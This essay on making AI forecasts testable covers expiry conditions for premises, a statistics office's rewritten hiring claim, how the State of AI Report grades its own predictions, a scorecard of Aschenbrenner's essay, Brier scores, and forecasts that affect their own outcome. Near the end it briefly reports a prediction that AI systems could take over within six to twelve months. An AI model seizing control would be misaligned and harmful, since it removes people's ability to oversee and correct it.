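This reply shows that policymakers need some view of the risk, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. The two groups in the institute's follow-up study, which estimated the risk at about 0.1% and 25%, would disagree about whether to buy the $10 billion safeguard. If the safeguard cost $4 billion, the threshold would be 0.08% and both groups would buy it, so the government would not need to decide which group was right. Unreliable estimates are most harmful when the threshold lies between them.

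The objection is strongest for distant events without precedent, such as human extinction. It barely applies to next year's benchmark scores, where forecasters have past results and simple baselines, and can check their forecasts within months. The pace of AI's economic effects is a harder case because Narayanan and Kapoor's reference class, earlier general-purpose technologies, is small, and their critics deny that AI belongs in it. If AI can do much of the work of adoption, electricity and the internet are poor guides to how long adoption will take, because neither could reorganise a factory or an office by itself.

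## Writing an analysis that says when it stops holding

A new AI system can make one of an analysis's premises false. The author can prepare readers for this by telling them which premises to check, when to check them, and what follows if one has failed.

### A procedure for authors

1. **List the capability premises.** Include the unstated ones. Advice to keep training translators, for example, usually assumes something about machine translation.
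2. **Date each premise and name the systems.** Give the date of the evidence as well as the date of publication, and say which tools the systems had.
3. **State an expiry condition.** Say who could observe it.
4. **Give a probability that the premise will still hold on a chosen date.** The best date is usually the one on which somebody has to act on the conclusion.
5. **Say which conclusions fall with the premise and which remain.**
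6. **Set a review date.**
7. **Keep the original wording public.** Add corrections below it, with their dates.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2024 January 01* (Brooks, 2024) is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's sixth yearly review of predictions he made on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He had promised these reviews from the start, so readers would have noticed if he had skipped an embarrassing year. A review can also come early. Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter, but they published their November update less than three months after the previous one because of METR's report on Anthropic.

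### A rewritten paragraph

Suppose that a national statistics office published this in December 2026:

> AI cannot yet carry out week-long projects. Our analysts can therefore use it only for small parts of their work, and we do not need to change how many analysts we hire. A named official will continue to sign every report.

The first sentence doesn't specify what kind of project it means or how often a system would have to succeed. On one reading it is already false, since *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. On another it is nearly false, because the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured is about two-thirds of a 40-hour week. It may also stay true for some time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six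 models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

Following the procedure, the office might write:

> As of 5 December 2026, we know of no AI system that can complete at least half of our 40-hour analysis projects, without human help, to the standard we expect of an analyst. This includes systems such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra with access to our data and software, though we have not yet tested them on whole projects. We think there is an 85% chance that no system can do this today, and a 60% chance that none will be able to on 1 June 2027, when we plan next year's hiring. We will treat this claim as false if a system completes at least 10 of 20 randomly chosen past projects, and then at least 10 of another 20. Two analysts will grade the work without knowing who did it. If that happens, we should stop limiting AI to small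 parts of projects and reconsider how many analysts we hire. A named official will still sign every report, because the law requires it. We will review this page by 1 March 2027 and keep the present wording online.

The new version is much longer, so an author would rewrite only the premises essential to the argument this way. It also shows that the office had no direct evidence for its main claim, which readers couldn't tell from the original paragraph.

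To get the 60%, the office could start from METR's trend. Going from 27 hours to 40 takes 0.57 doublings, which is two months at a doubling time of 3.6 months and four months at seven. If the office's projects are like METR's tasks, the claim will therefore probably fail before June. If they are much harder for AI, as Hong's result suggests they might be, it will probably hold. The office might weigh the two possibilities like this:

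| | Probability | Claim true today | Claim true on 1 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects are like METR's tasks | 40% | 70% | 15% |
| Projects are much harder for AI | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| Overall | | 85% | 60% |

The second set of 20 projects makes it less likely that a system passes by luck. A system with a true success rate of 40% has a 24% chance of passing the first set. If the office tried three such systems, and their results were independent, there would be a 57% chance that at least one passed. Requiring a second pass lowers each system's chance to 6%. But a system with a true success rate of 60% would pass both sets only about 76% of the time, so the office might recognise the capability late.

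### The State of AI Report's predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them itself a year later. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 that it has graded, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

The authors publish a reason for each grade they give their predictions, so readers can see how much depends on the grader. In 2021 they predicted that a small model would match the record of 90.88% on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the record-holder's parameters, or weights. They counted this as a hit because Google's MaxViT scored 89.53%, although that was below the record and MaxViT had about a fifth of the record-holder's parameters. They also counted a 2023 prediction that an AI-generated song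 would enter the top ten of a major US chart or Spotify's list of top hits. They cited one song that "already did this" and another that reached number 27 in Germany. Someone else might have graded both predictions as partial hits or misses.

The site promises never to edit the original wording after publication. But *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) notes that the 2024 edition changed "acquires" to "acquires or builds" in a 2023 prediction about an AI company acquiring a maker of chips for running models. State of AI Report graded the prediction as a hit. The note lets readers find the change, but they still have to work out whether the original prediction came true.

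Partial hits make the record harder to interpret. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% with no credit for partial hits, 45% with half credit and 70% with full credit. One partial hit was the prediction that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026. It was graded before anyone could know how that opposition would affect the November vote, though it could have been left open.

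An outside grader would remove one source of bias. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, the blogger dantaylorwatt, who had graded the previous year's predictions alone, asked three AI assistants to grade a new set. ChatGPT gave eight out of ten to a prediction that Google would lead in AI video generation. Outside graders don't solve the problem of vague wording, because the assistants still had to decide what "lead" meant.

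The State of AI Report's predictions also come without probabilities, so we can't tell much about the authors' judgement from the 48% that came true. If they had privately given every prediction a 48% chance, their Brier score would be 0.25. If they had given every prediction a 90% chance, it would be 0.43. If they had given 90% to the predictions that came true and 10% to the rest, it would be an excellent 0.01.

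Readers also can't tell how hard the predictions were. The forecasters describe most of them as unlikely events, but *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, says that year's predictions mostly seemed like "matters of course". Its example is a prediction that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, which the forecasters later graded as a miss. If they had given it a 20% chance, readers would have known that they did not expect it to happen.

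One of the nine open predictions for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Unless the authors define artificial general intelligence beforehand, they will have to choose a definition after they know what happened.

### A scorecard with conditions for changing its verdicts

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay which argued that AI might be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Two years later, Edison's *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rated three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Edison also stated what would change some of the verdicts:

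| Prediction | Verdict in June 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | On track | Wrong if, by the end of 2026, models can't complete most representative entry-level office tasks without human clean-up |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track | Wrong if the next generation is more than tenfold below the trend, or a major company publicly gives up on scaling |
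| Open models fade | Wrong | Open if they fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations, or if they depend on copying the leading models' outputs and companies find a lasting way to block this |
| AI does an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Open | Wrong if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028 |

These conditions are useful in an argument. A reader objected that the prediction that open models would fade was not clearly wrong, because they were still far behind. Edison conceded that the margin wasn't huge and pointed to the 18-month condition, so both now know which measurement would favour the reader's view.

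Some of the conditions are weaker than they look. Since the essay predicted tenfold growth a year, effective compute would have to stop growing for a whole year to fall tenfold below the trend. If it grew at half the predicted rate on a logarithmic scale, this would take two years. The condition about college graduates requires finished work that nobody has to correct, but Edison's evidence in June came partly from benchmarks. Hong's test suggests that models may fail this standard, although a research group's tasks are not typical entry-level work. The condition for AI research has a deadline but no threshold. Edison was right to ask readers to help define "meaningful" before the deadline, but anyone who suggests a definition in late 2027 will already have a good idea of whether AI meets it.

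Edison also acknowledges that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so a scorecard may neglect strategic claims that matter more. In another review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. The State of AI Report had a similar record in July 2026. With half credit for partial hits, it scored 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics, though the second score covers only four predictions.

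### What a deadline adds

The 2018 State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. The 2019 report graded this as a miss, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. A company that moved its suppliers in 2018 would have paid for the change years too early, while one that dismissed the idea after 2019 would have been unprepared. Without a deadline, the prediction could not have been wrong in 2019, and it would not have helped either company decide when to move.

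The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for solving a set of famous mathematical problems called the Millennium Prize problems. In 2024 Aidan McLau wrote that it was "likely (p=.6)" that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one in 2025. Jessica Taylor graded this as false in *2025 in AI predictions*. On 20 November 2026, less than 11 months after the deadline, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the problems.

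McLau's prediction was wrong about both the date and the system. Its Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. A single miss at 60% is weak evidence of poor judgement, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions fail 40% of the time. It is also weak evidence that McLau was wrong about where AI was heading. Someone who thought AI was decades away from such a proof would have scored better on the 2025 question despite being much more wrong about AI progress.

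Forecasters can show this difference by giving probabilities for several years. Suppose that two people had made these forecasts in 2024 of when AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem:

| | In 2025 | In 2026 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold forecaster | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 2% | 97% |

The sceptic has a far better Brier score on whether it would happen by the end of 2025 (0.0001 against 0.36), but the bold forecaster has a far better one on whether it would happen by the end of 2026 (0.06 against 0.94). The bold forecaster also gave 7.5 times as much probability to the year in which it happened. McLau published only one probability, so we can't tell whether he deserves this kind of credit.

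The word "solves" would also have needed a definition. Alpöge guided the work and Claude supplied much of the proof, so a question about whether a model solved the problem alone might resolve differently from one about whether AI helped. A question about the prize would still have been open when Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) appeared, because the Clay Institute had not yet recognised the proof.

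The correctness of the proof was easier to settle because the criteria already existed. Eight days before its release, a mathematics blog had published four criteria for accepting a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four:

- The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
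- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Independent checking programs accept the proof.

Dozens of people compiled the code, so nobody had to rely on the word of Alpöge or Anthropic. Few claims about AI can have such exact criteria, but authors can usually publish their criteria before the result is known and let someone else apply them.

### Pressures on honesty

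A bold forecast can help the head of an AI company attract investors, customers and staff. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." Taylor, who took September 2025 as the deadline, graded this as false "in the relevant sense". She did not think the number of lines was a relevant measure, but Amodei had not said how to measure the 90% or whose code he meant. Taylor therefore had to choose a standard afterwards, which gives a sceptical grader the same freedom a company has when it judges its own goals.

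A company with an interest in bold forecasts can still forecast too low. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two years ahead of that schedule, with a competitor's model.

Brooks argues that hype also draws venture capital towards untested ideas with enormous promised payoffs, and young researchers towards fashionable topics. Critics of AI can benefit too, since an audience tired of hype may reward predictions of disappointment. A forecaster's motives are a reason to check the forecast's wording carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic, predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of a published list of tasks by the end of that year. The prediction had a number and a deadline, and Taylor graded it as correct.

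People also remember successes selectively. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* opens its list with the prediction about data centres and elections, which the authors had graded as only a partial hit. The page gives the grade and the overall record, but a reader who saw only the list would think the authors were much more accurate than they are. Registering forecasts with someone else makes it harder to leave out the bad ones later. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she recorded her forecasts for 2025 in an outside survey on 13 December 2024.

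Collections of other people's predictions have a different bias. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded, nine were wrong because they overestimated progress. Taylor points out that people who expect impressive progress are more likely to make notable short-range predictions. The Hypermind forecasters, who all answered the same questions, underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Such a survey is better evidence of what informed people expect, because forecasters can't skip questions where they have nothing exciting to predict.

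Finally, an author can hedge so much that no result would count against the forecast. "AI may transform research within a few years" is compatible with almost any outcome. But a forecast with a wide range can still be tested if it states probabilities. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has said that the next major approach to AI will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", and that nobody knows. If "probably" meant an 80% chance, with the rest split equally between earlier and later, he would be giving a 10% chance to an arrival within five years. Readers could then count such an arrival against him, even though he would be just as uncertain as before.

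### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

A warning about AI may prompt companies or governments to prevent what it predicts. Suppose that a forecaster gives a dangerous AI system a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If s is the probability of a slowdown, the overall chance is

0.7(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.7 − 0.6s

With a 25% chance of a slowdown, this is 55%. If the warning raises that chance to 60%, the figure falls to 34%, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

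Publishing only the overall figure can therefore make it wrong. Suppose that policymakers respond in proportion to the warning, so that a published figure of x makes the chance of a slowdown equal to x. If the forecaster publishes 70%, the true chance becomes 28%. If they publish 10%, it becomes 64%. The only figure that remains correct after publication is the one that satisfies

x = 0.7 − 0.6x

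which gives x = 0.7/1.6, or about 44%. In practice, nobody knows how policymakers will respond, so a forecaster can't calculate this figure reliably.

Publishing the two conditional figures, 70% and 10%, is better because a reaction to the warning changes only which one applies. Lifland and colleagues made their forecast for 2027 conditional in this way. A scenario can do the same with branches, like the two endings that Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote for AI 2027, as long as it also includes the probability of each branch.

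The forecaster needs to define the condition, or people can use it to excuse a failed forecast. In November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to 12 months, and called for a pause. If no takeover happens, supporters of the warning could claim that any delayed model was the pause that prevented it, and critics could call the warning a false alarm even if there was a real pause. A forecaster can prevent both by specifying, for example, that a slowdown means at least two of the three leading companies stop training more capable models for six months. If that doesn't happen, the 70% forecast counts.

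A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If a confident prediction of rapid progress persuades investors to pay for more data centres, progress may speed up. The forecaster can give separate probabilities for different levels of spending on computing power, so that the effect of the extra investment isn't mistaken for foresight.
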